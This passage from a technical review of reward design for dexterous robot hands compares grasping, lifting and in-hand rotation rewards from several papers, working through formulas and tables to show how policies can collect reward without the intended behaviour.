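Another option is to use only the finger that is farthest away. Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, taught a humanoid robot with a 20-joint hand to catch thrown objects. Their grasp term is

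e^(−10(m − r))

where m is the distance from the object's centre to the farthest fingertip and r is the object's approximate radius, both in metres.

The choice affects which hand positions receive a higher reward. The table compares two positions of a five-fingered hand, where d is a fingertip's distance from the surface.

| Formula | All five fingertips 2 cm away | Four touching, one 10 cm away |
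|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Average of e^(−20d) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| e^(−10d) for the farthest fingertip | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The sum is the same for both positions. The average is higher for the second, because e^(−20d) is steepest near the surface and moving a distant finger changes it little. Bringing the idle finger from 10 cm to 9 cm adds 0.006 to the average but 0.039 to the farthest-finger term. But if all five fingers are equally far away, moving one of them closer adds nothing to the farthest-finger term.

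Shukla and colleagues use an approximate radius instead of computing exact surface distances, which speeds up the simulation. The approximation suits the simple shapes they trained on but would distort the reward for long objects. For a bar with an assumed radius of 5 cm, a fingertip touching its side 2 cm from the centre would score 1.35, while one touching its end 10 cm from the centre would score 0.61.

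A distance term can also give each finger its own target. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment*, converted videos of people handling objects into movements for robot hands. The videos provide a contact point for each finger involved. The approach reward is the amount by which the summed distance to these points falls below its previous minimum, so hovering earns nothing. (The paper gives the starting minimum as minus infinity, which would keep the reward at zero forever. This is presumably a misprint.)

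### Counting contacts

Once the fingers reach the object, most of these rewards count contacts. Wu and colleagues give 1 point per step for each segment of the hand that touches it. If their distances are in metres, the contact term far outweighs the distance term, since moving 16 segments 10 cm closer adds only 0.48 points.

A plain count of contacts keeps rising as more of the hand touches the object, even after the grip is secure. In *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the Lee team that worked on stacking odd shapes) cap the count at seven, because fully immobilizing a rigid object without friction takes at least seven point contacts. Seven contacts may not be enough if they are all on the same side, and with friction fewer can be enough, as when a thumb and one finger hold a pen.

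Their contact count is zero unless the palm is near the object and there are at least three contacts. The third contact therefore raises the reward from 0 to 3, while the first two add nothing to it. A two-finger grasp check creates the same lack of guidance.

Xu and colleagues reward contact that is spread across the hand. The first part of their reward term is the fraction of the hand's segments that touch the object. The second is five times the fraction of the hand's touch-sensor points in contact, with a small penalty if there is no contact. The full-hand version has 1,000 of these points.

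### Conditions for the lifting reward

Bai and colleagues give no lifting reward unless the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object, a condition they adopted from DexPoint, a 2022 system for grasping with robot hands. When the condition is met, the reward for the first 2 cm is 100 times the height in metres, reaching 2. Above 2 cm, the reward is 15, minus up to 5 for the wrong orientation and up to 5 for distance from the target.

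Suppose the target is 10 cm straight up and the object keeps the right orientation. The lifting reward rises smoothly to 2, jumps to 11 as the object passes 2 cm, and then climbs to 15 at the target. The complete reward multiplies these values by 20. The reward therefore guides the policy at every height and adds a large incentive to lift the object clear of the table.

The thumb condition is stricter than counting any two contacts, but it doesn't check that the thumb and finger press from opposite sides, so both could rest on top of a box. The condition also rules out some good grips, such as hooking four fingers through a bag handle without using the thumb.

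The lifting reward in *ETac* follows UniDexGrasp, a 2023 system for grasping many kinds of object. It is

1.5 × (f − 2Δh)

where f is the upward force on the base of the hand and Δh is how far the object is below its target height. Xu and colleagues describe this reward as starting once the hand has a grasp, but the formula checks only distances. The base of the hand must be within 12 cm of the object, and the fingertip distances must add up to no more than 25 cm, an average of 5 cm per finger.

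An empty hand pulling upwards beside the object can therefore earn the lifting reward until it leaves that zone. The reward can also be negative. If the object is 20 cm below its target and the hand isn't pulling up, entering the zone lowers the reward by 0.6 per step.

The same system gives 1 point for success and subtracts 2 for failure, which includes running out of time and dropping the object after lifting it. This is sensible because a policy that never tries to lift the object loses as much as one that lifts and then drops it.

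Lee and colleagues reward the palm for reaching a commanded position and orientation, but only while their contact check passes. The check is essential because the lifting reward doesn't measure the object's height. Wu and colleagues don't list a lifting reward. Their policy has 120 steps to grasp the object, then a separate signal raises the hand for the last 30.

### How a hand can earn reward without a good grasp

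A policy can still collect reward without holding the object properly, even when the reward uses several distances and contacts. The table lists four failures that occur only with multi-fingered hands or are worse with them.

| Failure | Possible fixes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some fingers touch while others stay away | Require all fingers to be near, or reward the farthest one | Given as the reason for a design choice, without a count |
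| The back of the hand touches the object | Reward the palm for facing the object, or count only palm-side contacts | Inferred from the formulas |
| The hand pins the object to the table | Make lifting worth much more than contact, and penalize pressing on the table | Inferred from the formulas |
| The fingers squeeze too hard | Penalize force above a limit | Inferred from the formulas |

Bai and colleagues address the first failure by giving the contact reward only when every fingertip is within 6 cm of its target. They say this is to stop some fingers from touching the object while others are still far away, but they don't report how often that happened without the condition. They also give a reward for imitating the human hand's posture only when the same condition is met.

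Foong and colleagues use some fingers to hold a block and keep the others free for a second job, such as pressing a button or picking up another block. They penalize any force the free fingers exert on the first block, with the penalty capped at 1.5 per step. The table shows how often the robot completed the second job without losing the first block, averaged over five seeds.

| Second job | Separate finger roles | All fingers used for everything |
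|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Press a button | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Twist a knob | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| Pick up a second block | 76.5% | 0% |

The difference is largest when the second job needs the most free fingers. This comparison removes the finger roles from both stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the force penalty. It does show that rewarding a hand for putting every finger on the object can produce a grip that is useless for the second job.

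*DexGrasp-Zero* could reward contact with the back of the hand because it counts the segments touching the object without distinguishing their fronts from their backs. If four segments touch the object with their backs, they earn 4 points per step for the first 120 steps, then lose contact when the hand rises. A proper grasp with four contacts earns 4 points per step for all 150 steps, so the useless contact earns 80% as much before discounting. The policies succeeded in 92% of trials on the training hands, which suggests this was uncommon.

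Lee and colleagues give the arm up to 1 point per step for turning the palm towards the object, with full credit anywhere within 30 degrees, which should guide the hand into a good starting position. But contacts add up to 7 points per step for the arm and 14 for the hand, whichever way the palm faces. In the full-hand version of *ETac*, the touch sensors cover only the front of the hand, so contacts on the back don't count towards that part of the contact reward.

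Pinning the object is an easy way to maintain contact because the table keeps it from moving away. In *ETac*, touching the object with half of the hand's segments and a fifth of its sensor points earns a reward of 1.5 per step, whether the hand is holding the object or pressing it down, while success adds only 1. Even so, the policies with full-hand sensors lifted the object in 84% of trials, so pinning can't have been their usual behaviour.

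Foong and colleagues make pinning much less attractive. Raising the block to a goal 20 cm away adds about 30 points per step, while the rewards for approaching and touching it total at most 12. The researchers also penalize the hand for pressing on the table. In the later pushing task, this penalty includes force between the held block and the table. If the same penalty were used during the first grasp, it would count the block's own weight, so the designer would have to subtract that weight.

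Too much force is harder to notice, because a simulated hand can still lift an object that it is squeezing too hard. Wu and colleagues subtract 0.5 × (f − f₀)² for each segment whose contact force f exceeds a limit f₀. If the forces are in newtons, an excess of about 1.4 newtons cancels the point for that contact. Because the excess is squared, the penalty is smaller when the same excess is spread over several fingers. An excess of 2 newtons loses 2 points on one finger but only 1 point in total when split evenly between two.

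The limit f₀ has to suit the object. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, three contacts pressing with 1 newton each can support at most about 150 grams. If f₀ were 1 newton, lifting anything heavier would require more contacts or incur a penalty.

### Do fingertip distances help or trap the policy?

Lee and colleagues warn that distance rewards for individual fingertips often trap policies in local minima, where no small change in behaviour improves the reward. They reward their hand policy only for the number of contacts, up to a cap, and penalise it for jerky motion and collisions.

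Such a trap could form if the reward uses the nearest point on the surface. Five fingertips on the near side of a cup then already have a total distance of zero, but some of them have to move away from the cup before the hand can surround it. In *Catch It All!*, where the farthest-finger term has a weight of 4, moving a fingertip 3 cm from the surface lowers the reward from 4.0 to about 3.0 per step. The policy has to go through this drop in reward before it can find a better grip.

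But the warning rests on a citation to a 2017 paper, not on a test of fingertip rewards. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues compared ways of controlling the robot. With separate policies for the arm and the hand, the five-fingered hand succeeded in 81.4% of simulated trials. A single policy that used the same low-level controller reached 80.9%, and a policy that controlled the joints directly reached 13.2%. These results show that a hand can learn to grasp without rewards based on fingertip distances, but not that adding them would have made grasping worse. The system still rewards moving the palm toward the object.

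Shukla and colleagues compared five versions of the reward's grasp term by training catching policies with each, keeping the term for bringing the palm close to the object in all five. They then tested the policies in the training simulator and in a second one with different contact physics.

| Grasp term | Training simulator, underhand | Training simulator, overhand | Second simulator, underhand | Second simulator, overhand |
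|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest fingertip | 79.5% | 60.0% | 81.6% | 22.1% |
| Extra weight on palm distance | 73.8% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 8.2% |
| Time the object stays in the hand | 17.1% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Contacts | 9.0% | 22.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Farthest fingertip and contacts | 33.1% | 31.1% | 15.3% | 1.1% |

The fingertip term was only slightly better than palm distance in the training simulator, but much better in the second simulator, where the underhand success rate was 81.6% with the fingertip term and 16.2% with palm distance. This is probably because the palm-distance policy relied on details of the training simulator's contacts, while fingers that closed around the object were less sensitive to them.

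The contact reward did much worse than the palm-distance reward, even in the training simulator. It gave credit for up to three fingers, plus a bonus for the palm once two fingers were touching, so it didn't require an unrealistic number of contacts. Shukla and colleagues don't explain why it failed, but early attempts to make contact may have knocked the object away.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The combined reward gave the fingertip term half its usual weight, so the contacts don't fully explain the combined reward's poor result. The error ranges also cover only variation between test throws, so another training run with the same reward could have given a different result. Another run probably wouldn't reverse the large underhand gap in the second simulator, but the smaller gaps are less certain.

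The two papers are therefore compatible. *Catch It All!* is good evidence for a fingertip term in catching, where the hand has only a moment to close and contact comes too late to guide it. On a tabletop, the object stays within reach while the policy tries different grips, so there is more time for a contact reward to guide the hand. Even on a tabletop, though, the case against fingertip distances is unproven.

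The reward in *DexGrasp-Zero* combines distances with contacts and worked well on several hands, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing either part. The only reward term they removed was a penalty for commanding movements that a particular hand can't make. They removed it together with the policy input that specifies which movements are possible, and success on unfamiliar hands fell from 85% to 63%.

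The closest evidence of harm comes from Bai and colleagues, whose method did worse on small objects. The target points for the fingers were so close together that the fingers got in each other's way and formed poor grips. This problem comes from assigning each finger a target, so a reward term that only measures distance to the object's surface might avoid it.

### From simulated contacts to real hands

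Several of these terms depend on information that a real robot usually lacks. The robot can calculate its fingertip positions from its joint angles and estimate the object's position with a camera. But it can't measure contact or force on each segment without touch sensors, and it can't directly measure how hard the object presses on the table.

As with grippers, a reward can still use contact information during training in simulation, as long as the finished policy doesn't need it. Lee and colleagues' policies observe the robot's joints and a box describing the object's position, orientation and size, but not contacts. The real hand lifted 22 of 26 unfamiliar objects within a few attempts. It failed on a flat plate, a thin screwdriver, a small chess piece and a slippery metal sheet.

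If a policy observes information available only in simulation, designers can train a second policy to copy the first. Wu and colleagues first trained a teacher that observes contacts and forces. They then trained a student that lacks those inputs but can infer some of the missing information from a memory of recent observations. In 50 trials on each of three real hands, the student succeeded 88%, 86% and 72% of the time.

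Shukla and colleagues used the same approach for catching. Their teacher observes the object's exact position, while the student gets noisy camera estimates and a one-second history. In the training simulator, the student's success rates were 54.4% for underhand throws and 49.4% for overhand throws, compared with 2.2% and 5.8% for a policy trained directly on the noisy estimates. On the real robot, the student caught 14 of 36 underhand throws and 13 of 36 overhand throws.

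Two of the teams replayed movements from simulation instead of running the policy on the robot. Foong and colleagues stored 50 successful attempts for each task and chose the one whose starting block position best matched the real block's. The robot completed both jobs in 4 to 10 of 15 trials, depending on the task. It often dropped the first block while doing the second job, which a replayed movement can't correct. Bai and colleagues replayed shaking, pouring and stamping movements on a real LEAP hand. They report that the hand reproduced the movements but don't give a success rate.

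## Rewards for turning an object in the hand

A robot that has picked up a screwdriver usually has to turn it before using it. In-hand reorientation means turning an object to a target orientation with the fingers while the hand keeps holding it. The usual rewards resemble the distance rewards for grasping, but they use the angle between the current and target orientations instead of a distance. The new difficulty is that almost any finger movement that could turn the object could also make the hand drop it.

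### Measuring the orientation error

A single rotation about the right axis can bring the object from any orientation to its target orientation. The angle of that rotation is the orientation error. It is never more than 180°, because turning the object 200° one way has the same result as turning it 160° the other way. Papers often give the error in radians. One radian is about 57.3°, so the maximum error is about 3.14 radians.

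Most simulators store an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. For a rotation by an angle θ about an axis, the quaternion is

(cos(θ/2), x sin(θ/2), y sin(θ/2), z sin(θ/2))

where (x, y, z) is an arrow of length 1 along the axis. Multiplying two quaternions combines their rotations, and changing the signs of the last three numbers reverses a rotation. To compare two orientations, the software multiplies the current one by the reversed target. The product describes the rotation between them, and the error is

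2 × arcsin(length of the last three numbers)

where the length is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a cube starts unrotated, with the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0), and its target is a quarter turn about the vertical axis, (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707). Multiplying the starting quaternion by the conjugate of the target gives (0.707, 0, 0, −0.707). The last three numbers have a length of 0.707, whose arcsine is 45°, and doubling that gives an error of 90°. If the target adds a second quarter turn about a horizontal axis, the length rises to 0.866 and the error to 120°. The error is less than 180° because a single 120° turn about the cube's diagonal gives the same orientation as the two quarter turns.

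Every orientation can be written as either of two quaternions, whose four numbers have opposite signs. The error formula gives the same angle for both, so the reward is unaffected. But if a policy observes the quaternion, its input may jump while the object turns smoothly. For this reason, *Closing the Reality Gap*, from ByteDance Seed, gives its policy a six-number description of the orientation instead.

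An attempt usually counts as a success when the orientation error falls below a tolerance, most often 0.4 radians (23°) or 0.1 radians (5.7°). A random orientation falls within 0.4 radians of the target about once in 300 tries, but within 0.1 radians only about once in 19,000.

### Progress and inverse-angle rewards

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained OpenAI's five-fingered Shadow Hand to turn a block lying on its upturned palm. Whenever the block reached its goal, the hand received a new one. The reward at each step was

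d before the action − d after it

where d is the orientation error in radians. The hand also got 5 for each goal reached and −20 for dropping the block. This is the decrease-in-distance formula applied to an angle, and it lacks the discount that true potential-based shaping would need. A quarter turn earns 1.57 in total, however long it takes, plus 5 for reaching the goal.

The Shadow Hand task in *Isaac Gym* (2021), the paper on NVIDIA's older simulator, rewards the angle itself:

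1/(d + 0.1) − 10p − 0.0002 × (sum of squared actions)

Here p is the cube's distance in metres from its intended position in the hand. Reaching the goal adds 250. The code has a setting for a fall penalty, which applies when p reaches 24 cm, but its listed value is zero. (The printed formula for the angle has "max" where the code correctly limits the length to at most 1. Taken literally, it would give an error of 180° for every orientation.)

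The table shows the first term alone. The slope is roughly the extra reward per step for turning the cube one degree closer.

| Orientation error | Reward per step | Slope per degree | Holding still, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.31 | 0.002 | 31 |
| 90° | 0.60 | 0.006 | 60 |
| 0.4 radians | 2.0 | 0.07 | 200 |
| Just over 0.1 radians | 5.0 | 0.44 | 500 |

The progress reward gives the same amount for each degree the object turns toward the goal, and nothing for holding it still. The inverse-angle reward changes most steeply near the goal, and a hand that stops just short of the goal still receives 5 per step.

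A policy can even earn more by stopping short of the goal than by reaching it. With a discount of 0.99, holding the cube just outside a tolerance of 0.1 radians earns a discounted total of 500, twice the goal bonus. If new goals are random, the next one is 126° away on average. If we ignore the penalties and assume a steady turning speed, collecting the bonus and moving on to new goals earns more than holding the cube only if each goal takes less than about 100 steps, or 1.7 seconds at the standard version's 60 steps per second.

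A tolerance of 0.4 radians removes the problem, because waiting just outside it earns 200, which is less than a single bonus. The simulated hands in *Isaac Gym* reached more than 20 goals in a row, so they evidently didn't stall. But tightening the tolerance without raising the bonus makes stalling more attractive.

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire et al., 2022) used almost the same reward for a four-fingered Allegro Hand, with larger penalties for rapid movement. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur et al., 2022) also used an inverse-angle term. Its hand faced downwards, so at first it worked on objects lying on a table. The reward also had to penalize the distance between the fingertips and the object, because without that term the fingers barely touched the object during training.

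That is one of several ways rewards for turning can go wrong. Some have happened in training, and others follow from the reward formulas.

| Behaviour | Usual remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the object still | Soften the position penalty and add a large goal bonus | Reported |
| Swinging around the target | Require the object and fingers to slow down | Reported |
| Vibrating around one orientation | Measure the change in angle instead of the speed | Reported |
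| Relying on a table | Penalize contact between object and table | Reported |
| Resting the object on the palm | Reward turning only during fingertip contact | Inferred |
| Throwing the object to spin it | Cap the rewarded speed and penalize drops | Inferred |
| Crossing the tolerance repeatedly for the bonus | Set a new goal after each success | Inferred |

### Refusing to turn the object

According to *Closing the Reality Gap*, a reward for reducing the rotation error can teach a policy to hold the object still, because moving it risks a position penalty. This could happen with the reward in *Isaac Gym*, where moving the cube 1 cm out of place lowers the reward by 0.1 per step. To make up for that, a hand that starts 180° from the target rotation has to turn the cube about 45° towards it. A clumsy policy that shifts the cube by several centimetres whenever it tries to turn it would get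 more reward by keeping its fingers still.

The ByteDance team's hand turned a cube about a single axis, and each goal was 90° beyond the last. Their reward multiplies the angle score by a position score:

1/(d + ε) × 1/(1 + e^(α(p − δ)))

The second factor is close to 1 while the cube is well within a distance δ of its place, falls to 0.5 at δ and approaches 0 beyond it. The paper gives no values for the constants, so the figures here use illustrative values of ε = 0.1, α = 100 per metre and δ = 5 cm. With the cube 180° from its goal, a slip from 1 cm to 2 cm out of place lowers the reward by 0.009 per step, about a tenth of the reduction for the same slip in *Isaac Gym*. The hand can therefore shift the cube a little while learning to turn it and lose little reward, though losing the cube still removes the whole reward.

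The hand also receives a large bonus when the cube's angle and position are both within their limits, so it can't earn the bonus by tipping the cube out of the palm at the right angle. The team describes this combination as essential for getting the hand to turn the cube, but doesn't report how often a simpler reward failed.

A drop penalty can have the same effect as a position penalty. In OpenAI's 2018 task, the reward is 6.57 for a quarter turn to a goal and −20 for a drop. If the hand can leave the block safely on its palm for a reward of zero, attempting the turn is better on average only when the chance of a drop is below about 25%. A policy that drops the block one time in three would average −2.3 per attempt. The published policies still learned to turn the block, perhaps because an untrained hand moves at random and drops it anyway, so the policy has to learn to keep still too.

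Some reward designs, such as the one in *DeXtreme*'s reward table, have no drop penalty. A policy that drops the cube still loses the chance to earn later goal bonuses. This loss is small early in training, when the policy rarely reaches a goal, so the incentive to be careful grows as the policy improves.

Another option is to penalize inaction. A hand-spinning task reproduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* subtracts half the fall penalty when the time limit is reached. If the designer leaves the fall penalty at zero, there is no penalty for running out of time either. And with a discount of 0.99, a penalty 300 steps away has 5% of its full weight, so it does little to make the hand start moving.

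*AnyRotate* (2024) is a system for turning objects with a robot hand held at any angle to gravity. Its reward terms for good contact and stability start small and grow during training as the policy reaches more goals per episode, so the policy can learn to turn the object before these terms become large.

### Continuous rotation and clipped speed

Some tasks have no target orientation. The hand has to keep turning the object about a chosen axis, as when unscrewing a lid. The natural reward is angular velocity, the speed of turning in radians per second, positive in the desired direction and negative in the other.

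Designers usually clip this speed, which means that they limit it to a fixed range. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, trained an Allegro Hand with the reward

max(min(ω, r_max), r_min)

where ω is the angular velocity about the axis. An object turning faster than r_max earns no more than one turning at r_max. They subtracted penalties for the object's sideways speed, the hand's distance from its starting posture, and the motors' torque and energy use.

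*Aero Hand Open* (2026), which describes an open-source, cable-driven hand, sets no upper limit on its turning reward. The reward at each step is the angular velocity multiplied by the step length, 0.05 seconds, so the total over an episode is the angle turned, in radians. The fall penalty has a weight of −100, but the same multiplication reduces it to −5, so a drop cancels the reward for 5 radians of turning, or about 0.8 of a full turn.

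Suppose the hand throws a cube so that it spins three times per second and falls out of bounds after half a second in the air. The next table compares this throw with other behaviours, excluding the penalty for sudden changes in motor commands.

| Behaviour | Total without a clip | Total with speed clipped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the cube still | 0 | 0 |
| Throwing and dropping it | 4.4 | −4.75 |
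| Turning it at 0.5 radians per second for 20 seconds | 10 | 10 |
| Turning it at 2 radians per second for 20 seconds | 40 | 10 |

Without the clip, throwing the object earns more reward than doing nothing but less than turning it steadily, whereas the clip makes throwing the least rewarded of the four behaviors. The paper doesn't report throwing, and its penalty on changing commands would reduce the reward for a violent flick.

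The drawback of clipping, shown in the last row, is that the hand earns no extra reward for turning the cube faster than the limit. Some designers want this. *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) uses a progress reward that counts at most 0.1 radians of rotation per step because, according to the paper, slow, controlled turning works better when the policy moves from simulation to a real hand.

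A low limit on rewarded speed suits pen spinning less well. In *RoboPSer* (2026), the hand spins a pen around its thumb and catches it. The rotation reward is 1.25 times the pen's rotation speed, with the speed clipped at 0.5 radians per second, so the maximum is 0.625 per step. Once the pen has turned 270°, the reward switches permanently to a recovery term, worth at most 0.5 per step, for keeping the pen near the index fingertip. The penalty for dropping the pen is 50.

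Under the formula alone, a slow spin earns the most reward. At 0.5 radians per second, the first 270° would take 9.4 seconds, and every step would earn more than a step of recovery. A hand probably can't spin a pen that slowly without dropping it, so the need to keep hold of the pen may force a faster spin even though the reward doesn't encourage one. The switch to recovery is useful because a reward for rotation alone would not encourage the hand to stop the pen and catch it.

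### Gaining from backward turns

The lower limit, r_min, keeps one bad slip from outweighing many steps of good turning. However, if the two limits are the same size, a fast backward turn loses less reward than slower forward turning through the same angle gains. Suppose both limits are 0.5 radians per second and the hand acts 20 times per second. It turns the object forward at 0.5 radians per second for 19 steps, then snaps it back to where it started in one step. The forward steps add 9.5 to the reward and the backward step subtracts 0.5, for a total of 9. This is 90% of the 10 that the hand would get for turning steadily for all 20 steps, even though the object ends up where it started.

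This ratcheting is inferred from the formula, and a penalty on motor effort would discourage it. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) observed a related failure in *Rotating without Seeing*. Rewarding the simulator's angular velocity often led to undesirable motion, such as an object vibrating around one orientation. They attribute this to noise in the simulator's velocity readings, which arises because objects roll and slide across the palm in complicated ways. A velocity reading also describes a single instant, so an object that shakes back and forth between readings could appear to be turning steadily.

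They replaced the velocity with the angle the object had actually turned since the last step, and got consistent rotation across training runs. Their version is still clipped equally in both directions, so a large enough backward snap would be penalized for only part of its angle. The progress reward in the shape-conditioned work caps only the reward for forward rotation and subtracts the full angle of any backward rotation, so the ratcheting hand would get a total reward of zero.

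The opposite mistake is to ignore backward turns. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) rewards rotation only in the desired direction and penalizes rotation about other axes. This term doesn't seem to penalize turning backwards about the desired axis. If so, a hand that rocked an object back and forth at a constant speed would earn half as much as one that kept turning it at the same speed, even though rocking produces no net rotation. The paper's penalties on torque and mechanical work discourage rocking, but they also apply to useful turning.

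### Passing through the target

The OpenAI, *Isaac Gym* and *DeXtreme* tasks set a new goal after each success, so the hand has to turn the object to a different orientation to get the next bonus. If the goal stayed the same and the hand got a bonus each time the object came within tolerance of it, the hand could collect the bonus repeatedly by rocking the object in and out of that range.

Under this rule, an object that spins through the right orientation counts as much as one that stops there. Chen and colleagues found that controllers trained with an orientation-only success test tended to make the object swing around the target. They changed the test so that movement of the fingers or the object also counted against success. In their experience, stopping at a target was harder to learn than passing through it, but a robot needs to stop to use the object as a tool.

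In a separate test, Handa and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the cube just passing through the target orientation. They required it to stay within 0.4 radians of the target for several frames in a row. In simulation, the average number of consecutive goals fell from 38.4 with no hold to 33.3 with a 10-frame hold and 27.3 with a 20-frame hold. On the real hand, a 10-frame hold lowered the average over three days of trials from 25.1 to 19.2. The averages fell by less than a third even though the policy had never trained to hold the cube at the target, so most of its successes weren't just lucky passes. But 10 frames is about a third of a second if each frame is one control step, and the cube could still drift within the tolerance during that time.

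A stricter test uses only the error at the end of the episode. In the shape-conditioned work, an attempt succeeds if the error is below 0.4 radians after 10 seconds, so a policy that reaches the target after 4 seconds but is outside that limit at the end fails.

### Support from the palm or a table

Turning an object that lies on an upturned palm is much easier than turning one held only by the fingertips. In OpenAI's block task, the block was meant to rest on the palm. But if the designer wants a fingertip grip, a policy rewarded only for angular velocity can still earn the reward by rolling the object around on the palm.

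*On the Feasibility of Learning Finger-gaiting In-hand Manipulation with Intrinsic Sensing* (2021) rewards turning the object only while at least three fingertips, and no other part of the hand, touch it. A hand with four fingers can therefore lift only one at a time without losing the reward. This encourages finger-gaiting, which means lifting and replacing fingers one at a time. *Text2Touch* (2025) used language models to write the reward code. The best reward from one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, has a looser condition and becomes zero if fewer than two fingertips or more than two other parts of the hand touch the object.

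An explicit contact rule isn't always necessary. Qi and colleagues started every episode with the object in a fingertip grip and penalized the hand for moving far from that posture. A stable pattern of finger movements emerged without any reward for contact.

Chen and colleagues have clearer evidence about tables, because controllers trained with a table consistently dropped the object when they took the table away. They then kept the table during training but added a penalty for contact between it and the object. With this reward, a four-fingered hand learned to lift the object and turn it in the air, but a three-fingered hand did not. Keeping the table also let the controller pick up an object that the hand had dropped onto it and continue.

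### Results on real hands

The most common measure is the number of consecutive goals a hand reaches before it fails. OpenAI's team ended a trial when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50 goals. Each row of the table covers ten trials. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics more widely as the policy improves. The table takes that paper's block result from Handa and colleagues.

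| System | How it tracked the object | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Motion-capture markers | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, wrist locked | Motion-capture markers | 26.4 | 28.5 | 50 |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 | 46 |
| Akkaya and colleagues, widest randomization | Motion-capture markers | 32 | 42 | not given |
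| Handa and colleagues, highest mean | Cameras | 27.8 | 14 | 112 |
| Handa and colleagues, highest median | Cameras | 26.6 | 20.5 | 77 |

Handa and colleagues' two rows come from the same policy on different days. On a third day, its mean was 20.8. A few long trials have a large effect on these averages. If the trials that averaged 27.8 had stopped at 50 goals, as OpenAI's did, their mean would have been 20.5.

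Small differences in reliability per goal also produce large differences in the length of a run. If every goal has the same chance of success, a mean run of 18.8 goals corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per goal, and a mean of 27.8 to about 96.5%.

These results don't show whether the progress reward or the inverse-angle reward is better, because the hands, simulators and training methods were different. Randomizing the simulation also had a very large effect by itself. With OpenAI's reward unchanged, the median on the real hand fell from 13 to 0 when the policy was trained without randomization. A policy without memory reached a median of only 3.5 and often got stuck until time ran out. When a hand stops moving, the reward may therefore be fine, and the cause may be physical conditions that were missing from training.

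The tolerance used in training also affects the result. In simulation, policies from *Isaac Gym* trained with a tolerance of 0.1 radians reached up to 44 goals in a row when tested at 0.4 radians. Handa and colleagues used the same two tolerances. A policy trained this way has to bring the object closer to the target than the test requires, which leaves some margin for error on the real hand.

For single reorientations, Chen and colleagues measured the orientation error when the controller stopped the motion. With a table below and soft fingertips, the error was within 0.4 radians in 79% of trials on objects from the training set and 55% on new ones. It was within 0.8 radians in 98% and 86%. In the air, the hand dropped a toy truck in 23% of trials and a new, duck-shaped object in 56%. When the hand kept hold of the duck, the error was within 0.4 radians 75% of the time, so about a third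 of all duck trials met that limit.

For continuous rotation, Qi and colleagues measured the total angle turned in up to 30 seconds. On a set of heavy objects, their policy averaged 24 radians, or nearly four full turns, and almost never dropped the object. A policy trained with the same reward but without their method for adapting to each object reached 9.7 radians, so here too much of the result depended on something other than the reward.

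Work from 2025 and 2026 has spread to more kinds of hands, objects and sensors (*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026), so newer scores are not always higher. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) reran the *DeXtreme* task in simulation to compare exploration methods. Its best method averaged 12.3 goals in a row over five training runs, at a fixed level of randomization. On a real LEAP Hand, the best policy in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) averaged 2.0 goals over ten trials, which corresponds to a success rate of about 67% per goal. The policy was trained only on that hand, and the paper reports a large gap between simulation and reality despite careful calibration.

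The newer rewards keep the same basic parts. *PTLD* (2026), which turns objects by touch, combines the orientation error with a success bonus and another bonus for reaching several goals in a row. It also rewards fingertip contact and keeping the object centred. Because of the bonus for consecutive goals, dropping the object loses more reward as a run gets longer, even without a separate penalty for drops.

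*SERNF* (2026) uses the simplest reward in this section. The robot hand faces down with nothing underneath, and receives a reward of 1 for every 90° it turns a cube. It doesn't have to learn from this reward alone, because it starts with a policy that learned to turn the cube in simulation. The policy is then trained on the real robot in seven 15-minute sessions.

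## Unnatural hand motions and the use of human demonstrations

A robot hand can lift a cup, hold it at the target and earn the full reward with its fingers in a position no person would choose. The Adroit hand has 24 joints. A reward for the cup's position depends on three numbers, and a reward for touching the cup with all five fingertips adds five conditions, one for each fingertip's distance from the surface. Many of the postures that meet these conditions would drop the cup, but many others would hold it, and those all earn the same reward. The reward is also the same whether the fingers move smoothly or twitch, as long as the cup stays in place.

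Researchers who call such motions unnatural may be making any of three complaints:

- **The motion looks odd.** This matters if people work near the robot, or if the next job needs a particular grip.
- **The motion fails when conditions change**, such as the object's weight or starting position.
- **The motion doesn't work on a real hand**, because the motors can't follow it or because the grip relies on an error in the simulator.

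A policy can have one of these faults without the others. In *ADEPT* (2026), policies that learned peg insertion from scratch sometimes held the peg with only the index and little fingers, which looked strange but worked. Another policy, which had first practised moving many different objects to target positions, wrapped its fingers around the peg much as a person would. Without further training, however, it often gripped the peg from below, which made insertion impossible.

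### Adding demonstrations to training

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, tested whether human examples help with all of this. They trained a simulated Adroit hand on four tasks:

- **Relocation:** pick up a ball and move it to a target.
- **In-hand manipulation:** turn a pen to a target orientation.
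- **Door opening:** undo a stiff latch and swing the door fully open.
- **Tool use:** pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board.

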